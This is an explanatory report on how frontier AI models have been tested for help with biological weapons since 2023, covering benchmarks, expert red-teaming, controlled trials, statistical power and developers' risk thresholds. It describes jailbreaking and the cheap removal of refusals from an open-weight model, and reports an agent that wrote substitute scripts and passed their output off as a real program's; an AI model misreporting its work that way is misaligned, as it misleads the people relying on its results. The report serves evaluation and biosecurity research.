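# AI help with biological weapons: what tests of frontier models have shown since 2023, and what they imply for 2030 and 2035

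## What a biological uplift evaluation measures

A biological uplift evaluation tests how much an AI model helps people with tasks on the way to a biological weapon. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) define it in nearly the same way in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting such tests. They add that uplift studies are often randomised controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to work with the model or, as a control group, without it. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude) run uplift evaluations before they release a model, and government institutes run their own.

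Developers usually treat biology as part of a larger category, CBRN: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biology gets most of the attention. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) gives one reason: biological and chemical threats require less material than radiological and nuclear ones. A contagious agent can also keep spreading after its release, unlike a chemical. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety report for one of its models, puts biology ahead of chemistry, citing the higher potential severity of biological threats. Anthropic (2023) began its misuse testing with bioweapons, and Google DeepMind's first framework (2024) set danger levels for biology but not for the other three.

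Uplift evaluations use internet access as the baseline because much of the relevant knowledge is already online or in textbooks, and a model that only repeats it gives an attacker nothing new. A baseline of no resources at all would count everything a search engine can find as help from the model. For example, Anthropic judged in 2023 that Claude 2 could supply information relevant to catastrophic misuse, sometimes information that was hard to find elsewhere, but that either a search engine would have done about as well or the answers were too unreliable to raise the danger much.

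### The kinds of evidence

The easiest evidence to collect comes from question benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers that a developer can put to every new model. Scores depend heavily on the format. One benchmark, ProtocolQA, covers faults in laboratory protocols. METR's *Pre Frontier Safety Framework*, a document from a non-profit that tests AI models, lists a human expert score of 79% on the multiple-choice version. OpenAI rewrote 108 of the questions without answer options, and 19 scientists with doctorates had a median score of 42%. These were different experts, so the gap is only a rough measure of how much the options help. A more basic limit is that nobody works with the model in a benchmark, so the score doesn't measure how well a person could use its answers.

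Long written tasks are somewhat closer to what an attacker would need. OpenAI built one set with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, covering five stages in the creation of a biological threat. The model writes long answers, and a second AI model, whose marking was checked against a biosecurity expert's, marks them using a rubric. These tasks can test whether a model keeps a complicated answer coherent. They are a weaker test of whether the answer would work, since a plan with one fatal mistake can still earn most of the marks. That weakness matters because the real processes are skill-intensive and prone to failure, according to the specialists Anthropic consulted for its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They also thought that AI would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long time.

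In expert red-teaming, specialists spend hours questioning a model as an attacker might, usually a version that its developer has trained not to refuse. Seven specialists spent three to five hours each on OpenAI's ChatGPT agent. They thought it could cut days of research to minutes for users with some laboratory experience, but they also found wrong details that could delay a semi-experienced user by months. A test scored against an answer key would be unlikely to produce such a finding. But red-teaming has no control group, and the experts are estimating what a novice (a person without specialist laboratory training) would do with the answers, even though they notice mistakes that a novice would follow.

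Agent tasks test whether a model can complete a piece of computer work, such as running biological design software, without a human user. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tried several on the same OpenAI system. In a routine DNA design exercise, the agent got a perfect score on nearly every run. In another exercise, it failed to install the program it needed, wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's own. Results like these help estimate how much of the planning and design a model could take over, but they provide little information about the work that someone must then do by hand.

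Controlled trials of written plans are the first of these tests to measure uplift directly. Anthropic ran one with groups of 8 to 10 people, according to a July 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The control group had basic internet resources, the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans. If participants are split fairly and the marker doesn't know which group wrote each plan, a difference in marks is good evidence that the model improved the plans. It doesn't show whether participants could carry them out, because much laboratory skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

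Only a controlled trial in a wet lab, where people carry out biological procedures by hand, tests whether a model helps with the practical work. Participants attempt real procedures on harmless materials, with or without the model, and the trial measures whether the experiment works. These trials provide the most realistic evidence available and are also the slowest and most expensive to run. However, the organisers supply the room, equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the harmless stand-in may be easier or harder to handle than the dangerous agent.

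The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model is dangerous, and that developers should judge on the accumulated evidence. It adds that nobody yet knows which combination of tests would be enough.

### Three ways to state the gap

Suppose 40% of the control group complete a task and 60% of the group with the model do. Three common ways to report this are as a difference of 20 percentage points, a ratio of 1.5 (60/40), or an odds ratio of 2.25. The odds ratio is the odds of success with the model (60 to 40) divided by the odds without it (40 to 60). All three describe the same result, but a headline of "2.25 times" sounds much more alarming than "20 points".

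The measures also give different results when the control group does very badly or very well. Each row below uses invented figures with the same 20-point difference.

| Succeed without the model | Succeed with the model | Difference | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 20 points | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 60% | 20 points | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 75% | 95% | 20 points | 1.27 | 6.3 |

The ratio of the success rate with the model to the rate without it is unstable when the task is hard. If 1 person in 50 succeeds without the model and 3 in 50 succeed with it, the ratio is three, but it rests on a difference of two people. If nobody in the control group succeeds, there is no ratio to report. An easy task limits how high the ratio can go. Once 80% of the control group succeed, it cannot exceed 1.25, even if everyone with the model succeeds. A ratio is therefore nearly impossible to interpret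 without the control group's score. In trials of written plans, the ratio often compares average marks, and a plan with twice the marks is not twice as likely to work.

The choice of baseline can also hide a trend. Suppose 20% of people succeed at a dangerous task with the internet and 40% with a model, and some years later the figures are 40% and 60%. The difference is still 20 points and the ratio has fallen from 2 to 1.5, yet many more people can now do the task. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a shifting goalpost. Some developers avoid it by fixing the baseline. By May 2025, Anthropic was comparing its models with the online resources of 2023, and OpenAI was comparing its own with the tools of 2021. But a fixed baseline gradually stops matching the resources attackers have. Anthropic had earlier closed a related loophole by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline.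 Otherwise, each developer could argue that its own model added nothing because its rivals' models were already dangerous.

### Why a small trial can miss a real effect

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Most uplift trials have been small enough that they could miss a real effect.

If the groups in the 40% and 60% example had 10 people each, 4 would succeed without the model and 6 with it. Even if the model made no difference, random assignment would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, about two times in three, so researchers would report no statistically significant difference. With ten successes overall, the split would have to be at least 8 to 2 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If a model truly raises the success rate from 40% to 60%, a trial of this size will produce a significant result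 only about one time in twenty.

The null result in such a trial therefore offers almost no reassurance. A rough 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 23 points worse with the model to 63 points better, so it includes both no effect and a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 20-point rise, the organisers would need about 100 people in each group. Detecting a doubling in the success rate from 5% to 10% would take well over 400 per group, which is a lot of people to train, supervise and pay in a laboratory. Scores on a scale carry more information than pass or fail, and a trial of written plans can use fewer participants, but only if the effect is large.

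A trial shows that uplift is small only if its entire confidence interval lies below the level that would be concerning. This is a much stricter requirement than failing to reach statistical significance. Human baselines on question benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend using a power calculation to choose the number of experts there too.

### The novice and expert thresholds

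An uplift figure needs something to compare it with. Between September 2023 and May 2024, three developers published capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they said they would apply stronger safeguards. Anthropic set out its thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind, which calls them critical capability levels, in its Frontier Safety Framework.

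| First version | Helping a novice make something known | Helping an expert make something new |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 (ASL-3) | Covered by a general clause: access to the model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse by spreading capabilities or lowering costs | Covered by the same clause: the model enables new methods of attack |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | High: anyone with basic training in the field can create a threat. Critical: anyone at all can create a known one | High: an expert can develop a novel threat. Critical: a highly dangerous novel one |
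| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "Bio amateur enablement": a non-expert can develop known biothreats | "Bio expert enablement": someone with a doctorate or more can develop novel biothreats |

ASL-3 stands for AI Safety Level 3, part of an Anthropic scheme loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Its 2023 wording mentioned neither novices nor experts. By May 2025 the policy had two separate thresholds, one for people with a basic science or engineering background and the other for state programmes with expert teams. In 2026 Anthropic changed the categories again, to CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. OpenAI also rearranged its levels. In its 2025 version, High covers novices and known threats, while Critical covers experts and highly dangerous new threats, or a system that can carry out the whole process without people. OpenAI's decisions from 2025 on use these later definitions.

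Measuring help for novices requires different evidence from measuring help for experts. Helping novices is dangerous because there are so many of them. Far more people have taken an introductory biology course than hold a doctorate in virology, and OpenAI described help for them as "a major increase in accessibility". A trial in which novices attempt a known, harmless procedure is a reasonable test of that. Experts could do more severe harm with a model's help, since existing vaccines and other defences may not work against a new agent. A controlled trial with experts is much harder to arrange because few people qualify, the task has no known answer, and testing whether an attempt succeeds would mean creating the agent. In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum found that its members fully agreed only on the importance of measuring help for low-skilled people.

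None of the three first versions defined words like "significantly" or "substantially" with a number. Even if a trial measured an uplift of 20 points with perfect precision, its organisers would still have to argue about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

### Ruling out and ruling in

In practice, developers have mostly asked an easier question, which is whether they can rule out danger by showing that a model is clearly below a threshold. An inexpensive test can show this while models are weak. In a hypothetical example from McCaslin and colleagues, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. Real laboratory work is harder than the test, so a model that scores below 60% very probably cannot coach anyone through it. For the same reason, a score above 60% is only minor evidence of danger and a reason for further testing. METR's draft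 likewise sets its cut-offs well below human expert scores, and a model must fall short on every listed benchmark to count as safely below the threshold.

Developers also deliberately built a safety margin into their tests. Anthropic designed its 2023 tests to trigger before a model reached the real danger threshold, and planned to repeat them each time effective compute (computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods) had grown fourfold. A model that triggers such a test may still be some way below that threshold.

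A low score may understate a model's abilities because the testers did not do enough to draw them out. A model can refuse a question it could have answered, and better prompts, extra training or new tools may bring out abilities that the test missed. Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a generative model can do, and OpenAI described its 2025 results as a lower bound. Using a low score to rule out danger therefore assumes that an attacker will not get much more out of the model than the testers did. That is a strong assumption for a model whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

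Ruling in means showing that a model has crossed the threshold. This takes stronger evidence than ruling out, because a developer must show that people do much better with the model and that the gain would carry over from a proxy task to the real one. No developer can test that carryover directly. Many results could fall in a wide band between the two, where the model is too capable to rule out but the evidence is too thin to rule in. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in this band in May 2025. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

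## 2023 to early 2024: first tests find little gain over the internet

The main fear in 2023 was that chatbots might increase the small number of people who know how to make a dangerous biological agent. Sandbrink argued in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) that they could do this by explaining existing science to anyone who asks. Three exercises that year seemed to support the fear, but none had a control group limited to the internet, so none could measure uplift.

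### The evidence behind the warnings

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one hour of a class at MIT in which three groups of three or four people without scientific training asked GPT-4 and other chatbots how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and directed the groups to published laboratory methods. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified them.

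A one-hour classroom exercise is weak evidence for that conclusion. The students had already heard experts discuss biological risks, they could use search engines alongside the chatbots, and the paper relied on what each group reported at the end. Nobody attempted laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits, calling the exercise qualitative and conceding that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic.

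Anthropic ran a longer exercise with better-qualified people. For *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months questioning a model without the monitoring that covered its public version. They found that it could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level. In July 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned a US Senate hearing that within two or three years, future models might supply the steps that were still missing, which would let many more people attempt a large-scale attack.

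Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, compared two versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so Meta can no longer control how Llama 2 is used. Seventeen participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in biology, spent one to three hours asking both versions openly malicious questions. The ordinary version almost always refused. The other version, which outside developers had retrained to answer everything, nearly always tried to help, and all but one participant found it much more useful. The retraining cost about $200, compared with several million dollars to train the original model.

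This is good evidence that refusals in an open-weight model are cheap to remove, but weak evidence about uplift, because every participant had both versions of the model and the web, leaving no web-only group for comparison. No participant gathered all the information needed to obtain the historical virus chosen for the exercise, although one came very close. The model's invented facts and citations wasted a lot of the participants' time.

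Gopal and colleagues expected critics to object that the same information was already online. They replied that a model saves people the work of finding and interpreting scattered sources, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. If a model does save that work, people who have one should write better plans than people who only have the internet, which a controlled trial can test.

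### RAND's comparison of attack plans

RAND, a US policy research institute, published the first such trial in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). RAND asked 12 teams of three to play attackers and write a plan for a biological attack. Most teams were meant to include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models. The four scenarios had different kinds of attacker, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model that the report calls LLM A, and one also had LLM B. RAND did not identify the models, which were available in summer 2023. Teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours.

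Four biology experts and four security experts rated the plans on a nine-point scale, from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored the plans in advance, met for two days to discuss their disagreements, and then gave final scores. Each plan's viability score was the geometric mean of its biological and operational scores (the square root of their product). A plan that scored 5 for operations and 1 for biology would get 2.2 rather than the ordinary average of 3, because good logistics can't make up for unworkable biology.

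| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

On average, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower than internet-only teams, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). Teams using LLM A scored 0.12 points above the internet-only teams and teams using LLM B scored 0.56 below, and neither difference was significant. The largest gain was 0.88 points in operational feasibility for LLM A's teams (p = 0.14), but they scored half a point below the internet-only teams on biology.

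Mouton and colleagues reported p-values but no confidence intervals. The 12 scores in the table imply a 95% interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better, so the result does not rule out a moderate benefit. A gain of 0.8 points would have raised the average score only to about 4.3, which on RAND's scale is still a plan with multiple flaws. No team wrote a plan that the judges considered satisfactory.

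RAND also ran three extra teams on the third scenario. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last of all 15. Both teams had a model, and RAND had no similar internet-only team to compare them with, so their low scores don't show whether a model helps novices. The third extra team was skilled at jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer despite its safeguards. It earned the highest score in the study, 5.24, but judging from the chat logs, this was probably due mainly to careful reading of the scientific literature. The judges also scored its plan without the discussion that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The makeup of a team seems to have mattered more than whether it had a model.

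### OpenAI's trial with GPT-4

In the same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half of each group also had GPT-4. Participants worked alone on five written tasks covering the stages of creating a biological threat. Each task involved a different agent, so nobody could combine the answers into one plan. The median participant took about three hours.

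Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks and the marking rubrics. One of its experts, a virologist, marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4, and a second expert checked the marks. The ten-point accuracy score measured whether an answer included every key step. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps that depended on it. Completeness measured whether the answer contained the practical details needed to carry out the steps.

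With GPT-4, average accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the experts and 0.25 points higher among the students. Completeness was 0.82 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. OpenAI cautioned that the gain in completeness might only reflect how much chatbots write, since someone using a search engine may find a detail and not write it down. The participants with GPT-4 were no faster, did not find the tasks easier and did not produce more original answers. On almost every task, more participants with GPT-4 than without it scored at least 8 for accuracy, OpenAI's threshold for concern, but those differences were not significant either.

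### A null result or a missed effect?

OpenAI said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else. Researchers who run many tests at the usual 5% level will get some significant results by luck. OpenAI guarded against this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Two groups, five tasks and five measures make 50 tests, and correcting for all of them would require a p-value below 0.001 in each. With 25 people in each arm, a model would need to raise scores by more than one standard deviation to have a good chance of meeting that threshold.

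The trial may have missed a real effect. Total accuracy was an obvious thing to test, and accuracy was higher with GPT-4 on almost every task in both groups. Some participants who had GPT-4 never used it, which would have reduced any measured benefit. OpenAI wrote that the model may increase experts' ability to find information about biological threats. It also argued that standard statistics are designed to avoid false alarms, whereas in safety testing, missing a real danger can be much worse.

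But the correction is meant to prevent researchers from picking one favourable result out of many. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which look only for improvement and already make a gain easier to call significant. A small real gain for the experts still seems more likely than none, but the trial could not establish it. OpenAI could not say whether 0.88 points would matter in practice, because nobody had worked out how large a gain would be dangerous. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that both studies were too limited to be treated as conclusive.

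### Why the two trials are hard to compare

RAND's teams used models with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users often went back to Google. LLM B refused less often, but its users lost time getting past its safeguards and checking its answers. The experts in OpenAI's trial had a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. RAND therefore tested how much a public chatbot helps someone who has to work around its refusals, while OpenAI's expert trial came closer to testing what the underlying model could do. OpenAI's setup is more relevant to an attacker who has a reliable jailbreak.

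Refusals also complicate the comparison between the two groups in OpenAI's study. The students used the ordinary GPT-4, and about 10% of their conversations contained a refusal, compared with about 1% for the experts, who used a different version. The experts gained more, but this could be due to their training, their version of the model, or chance.

The tasks were different too. Three people with weeks to read can find a lot without a model, while a person with half an hour per task has more use for a quick summary. RAND's judges rated whether a whole attack was feasible and Gryphon's checked separate answers against a list, so points on one scale can't be converted to points on the other.

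By early 2024, the evidence suggested that the public chatbots of the time made no large difference to attack planning by people with some relevant experience. GPT-4 without refusals may have helped experts a little. Both studies also suggested that information was not the main obstacle. OpenAI found that dangerous protocols were easier to find online than it had expected, yet bioterrorism was still rare. Mouton and colleagues counted 36 biological attacks, with a median death toll of zero, among 209,706 terrorist attacks in the previous 50 years. Materials, facilities and practical skill were plausible obstacles, and perhaps few people had wanted to try.

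The evidence did not support firm conclusions about complete novices. The students in OpenAI's study were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Nobody in either study did laboratory work. Mouton and colleagues said they had not measured how far the models were from being useful. The next generation of models could therefore have made their result out of date.

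### The sceptical review

In January 2024 a US government commission on biotechnology went further, saying that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a bioweapon because they offered nothing new beyond the internet. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues quoted this with approval in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published that December. They judged that current models posed no immediate risk, but added that it would be irresponsible to dismiss the possibility of future harm. Several of them worked at the AI developer Cohere or its research lab, and others were at universities.

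Peppin and colleagues supported their criticisms of the research better than their conclusion. They were right that the controlled studies had found no statistically significant uplift, but those studies were too small to rule it out. The evidence was also becoming outdated. By the time of the review, as they noted, OpenAI had already said that its newer o1 models could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat.

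They complained that Soice and colleagues had no internet baseline, but this criticism was already out of date because both RAND and OpenAI had included one. They also complained that researchers had tested access to information without connecting it to the later stages of an attack. Wet-lab trials with novices in 2025 and 2026 partly addressed this by testing practical work.

Peppin and colleagues also objected to reports that gave too little detail. Anthropic had claimed "minor uplift" for Claude 3 without giving a sample size or saying whether the result was significant. Reporting has since improved, though the STREAM reporting standard is only a proposal. Even in 2025, Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* described the result of a small trial with novices as "some amount of uplift". More usefully, it added that the best plan written with the model still contained mistakes that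 would make it fail.

The review also noted that Gryphon Scientific had been involved in three of the four studies it compared. Other organisations, including SecureBio and government institutes, now run tests. But Deloitte bought Gryphon in April 2024 and later graded plans for Anthropic, so the field is less independent than the change of name might suggest.

The paper's advice to concentrate on models built for biology, instead of all general-purpose ones, has held up less well, because the systems that led Anthropic and OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards in 2025 were general-purpose models. But its call for analysis of the whole path to an attack still stands. A trial can show that a model improves a written plan or a laboratory procedure, but researchers have no measured way to convert that improvement into a change in the probability of a successful attack.

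## 2024 to spring 2025: models overtake human experts on biology tests

AI developers released new models much faster than anyone could repeat a trial like RAND's, so most of the evidence from 2024 and early 2025 consists of benchmark scores. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the biological tests that developers reported for their latest models. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

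In early 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, models scored below human experts on most of the public benchmarks that Ho and Berg charted. By June 2025, the best models scored clearly above the experts on most of them. The chart combines developers' own figures with data from Justen (2025) and from a RAND study by Dev and colleagues (2025).

### The public benchmarks

The easiest of these tests is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is closer to a biologist's daily work. Its ProtocolQA questions cover faulty protocols, and its Cloning Scenarios are multi-step puzzles about cutting and joining DNA that each take a human expert 10 to 60 minutes with specialised software. BioLP-bench also tests troubleshooting, with short written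 answers. Ho and Berg's chart includes the biology section of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

OpenAI also used a private multiple-choice test from Gryphon Scientific that measured tacit knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of difficult questions about virology experiments that go wrong, followed in April 2025.

The scores below come from OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025); AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025); a 2024 blog post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*; and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #52*. Deep research is an OpenAI tool that uses an early version of the o3 model to search the web and write reports.

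| Test | Human experts | GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1-preview or o1 (late 2024) | Deep research or o3 (early 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 60% | – | 86% (o1) | 90% (deep research) |
| ProtocolQA, multiple choice | 79% | 57% | 81% (o1-preview) | 78% (o3) |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 42% (median) | – | – | 28% (deep research) |
| Cloning Scenarios | 60% | – | 39% (o1-preview) | – |
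| BioLP-bench | 38% | 17% | 36% (o1-preview) | above 38% (deep research) |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge | 63% (80th percentile) | 67% | 69% (o1-preview) | 72% (deep research) |
| VCT | 22.1% (average) | beat 53% of experts | beat 89% of experts (o1) | 43.8%, beat 94% of experts (o3) |

Testers used different prompts and tools, so differences of a few points mean little. For example, o3's ProtocolQA score is slightly below o1-preview's, which probably doesn't mean the newer model was worse at biology. On BioLP-bench, OpenAI found that o3-mini and every later model it tested beat the experts, but AI Frontiers reports a score of only 34% for o4-mini, a later model.

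With that caveat, o1-preview reached the expert score on multiple-choice ProtocolQA in September 2024, and OpenAI's models exceeded the expert score on BioLP-bench in early 2025. Ho and Berg considered LAB-Bench as a whole largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them.

The two ProtocolQA rows suggest that the answer options helped models even more than they helped people. Deep research scored 28% without the options, about 50 points below o3's 78% with them, while the experts' score fell by 37 points. The comparison is rough, but in February 2025 OpenAI's best system was still well behind scientists with doctorates at explaining what was wrong with an ordinary protocol without answer options.

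The human scores are uncertain too. BioLP-bench used graduate students as its experts because its creator could not afford more senior ones, he said in a comment on the 2024 blog post. He also pointed out that tests of supposedly similar skills gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 48%, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17% and Claude 7%. If both benchmarks measured a general ability to troubleshoot experiments, the gap between the models should have been more similar on the two.

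Models may also have seen published questions during training, so OpenAI treats its WMDP and BioLP-bench scores as contaminated. Deep research could also have looked up answers during the test, but web access added only two or three points on these benchmarks, so it probably didn't do this often. Comparing scores with and without web access doesn't show whether the model had already memorised answers.

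### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI rated GPT-4o as low risk for CBRN weapons in August 2024. A month later, its *o1 System Card* rated o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, the company's first models trained to reason at length before answering, as Medium. A Medium rating meant that a model could meaningfully help experts create a known threat. OpenAI could still release a model rated Medium, but a High rating, which then covered help for anyone with basic training in the field, would have required the company to hold the model back until safeguards had reduced the risk.

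OpenAI said that o1-preview fell short of High because creating a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that a model cannot replace. The company was preparing a wet-lab study with Los Alamos National Laboratory to test this, but released o1-preview before the study was finished. In the meantime, it relied on ProtocolQA, Cloning Scenarios and Gryphon's tacit knowledge questions.

Those three tests could rule out serious help for novices only if they were easier than coaching a beginner and o1-preview clearly failed them. *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* argues that they did not meet this standard. o1-preview did about as well on ProtocolQA as experts who could search the web. It scored 69% on the tacit knowledge questions, but OpenAI had published no human score for comparison. It did clearly worse than experts on Cloning Scenarios, where guessing would score 20%, but those puzzles may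 be harder than the cloning some viruses require, and other threats involve no cloning. The experts also had software that o1-preview lacked.

In February 2025, OpenAI reported the missing human score for the tacit knowledge test. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 63%, while GPT-4o had scored 67% the previous year. Unless OpenAI had changed the questions, GPT-4o, which it had rated as low risk, had already outscored about four in five of the experts.

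According to the same post, a model's score on its own may be a poor guide to how much it helps a person. In August 2024, OpenAI reported that novices with only the internet scored 20–30% on long written questions about biological threats, while novices who also had GPT-4o scored 50–70%. Experts with only the internet scored 30–50%. The novices' gain was much larger than the students' gain with GPT-4 in OpenAI's January trial, although the questions were different. But GPT-4o working alone scored about 0% on a test of the same kind, according to OpenAI's report on o1-preview. OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests. If it did not, the model helped people far more than its own score suggested, and a low score would be weak evidence that uplift was small.

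OpenAI gave o3-mini and then deep research the same Medium rating in early 2025. But in February it warned that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". It expected them to reach that point soon and said it was investing more in safeguards.

The results behind this statement were mixed. Every model OpenAI tested beat the average human score on 350 virology questions from SecureBio, and deep research had the highest score so far on the tacit knowledge test. Specialists from Signature Science, a scientific consultancy, thought deep research was better than o1 at connecting ideas from different sources. But it scored below experts on the written version of ProtocolQA and below the expert consensus score of 80% on the tacit knowledge test. The specialists also examined 31 attempts to design a new threat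 and found none that was both novel and technically feasible. A separate group of experts thought that deep research would not fully enable an average novice to create a biological threat.

OpenAI didn't say what score on any of these tests would count as High. So "on the cusp" was a judgment about the overall results and how quickly they were rising, and outsiders could not check it against a stated cut-off.

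### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published VCT in April 2025 with academic partners. They developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, who drew many of the questions from problems in their own experiments. Virologists with doctorates checked the questions. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks which of several statements about it are correct. The topics include growing viruses in cells and modifying them genetically. The test excludes openly hazardous material and molecular biology that is not specific to viruses.

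The questions focus on tacit knowledge because an attacker can download a protocol but not the experience needed to fix it when it fails. The writers tried to make the questions impossible to answer with a web search. According to Ho and Berg, some are so specialised that they approach the limits of what experts agree on.

Respondents must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. A question with five statements has 32 possible combinations of answers, so a random guess succeeds about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary question with four options. The expert average of 22.1% is therefore well above chance, though still low.

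Virologists specialise narrowly, and someone who works on one family of viruses may know little about the methods used for another. VCT's developers therefore gave each expert questions from that expert's sub-field, excluding any they had written or reviewed, and let them use the internet. The developers then compared each model with each expert on that expert's questions. This comparison is much harder for the models than one with a general group of biologists. However, each expert answered only part of the test, so individual scores and the percentage of experts a model beat are less certain than the overall average.

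OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the full test, about twice the experts' average of 22.1%, and beat 94% of the experts in their own specialities. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, according to Time's *New Lab Partner*. All but one of the leading models did better than the average expert.

The older GPT-4o, released in May 2024, beat 53% of the experts, so it was already about as good on these questions as the median virologist. Nobody could have known this from VCT at the time, because the test came out almost a year later. OpenAI had meanwhile rated GPT-4o as low risk. Either the VCT score or OpenAI's rating could be misleading, or matching a virologist on written questions may not be enough to help someone carry out an attack.

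In the AI Frontiers article, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Laura Hiscott argued from this result that biological risk had increased "by orders of magnitude", because only a few hundred people had trained in the top virology programmes, while hundreds of millions could now use a model with similar skills. They also pointed out that a developer could set its threshold so high that a real virologist would count as harmless.

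The second point is a good one. The first holds only if anyone with access to the model has the skills of a virologist, which VCT did not test. In each question, an expert has already selected and described the relevant facts about an experiment. A novice would have to notice that something had gone wrong, work out which details to report, and then be able to act on the model's answer. VCT measures a single reply, as Cai of SecureBio noted in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (2025), while real troubleshooting usually takes several rounds.

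### What saturation means

A model can outscore the average expert and still be far from a test's maximum score. Anthropic called VCT saturated in May 2025 because models had passed the expert score. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the best score was only 43.8%. For that to be the practical maximum, more than half the questions would have to be faulty, which they considered implausible given how carefully the virologists had checked them.

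The practical maximum on many tests is below 100%. Only 74% of GPQA's questions had answers that experts did not dispute, and only 43% of the virology questions in MMLU, another popular benchmark, were free of errors. On tests like these, further gains may mean that a model has learned to reproduce the answer key, including its mistakes.

Ho and Berg argued that VCT is substantially more informative about real biological risk than WMDP or LAB-Bench. WMDP's questions often resemble a science quiz, perhaps because its creators also wanted to help developers remove hazardous knowledge from models. ProtocolQA uses mistakes inserted into public protocols, so an attacker could simply download the correct version. VCT's questions come from real experiments with viruses and cover knowledge that is hard to find in print. This is a convincing reason to prefer VCT, but it doesn't establish how much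 a given score should raise an estimate of the risk. Ho and Berg remained sceptical about inferring uplift from question tests and called for harder evaluations.

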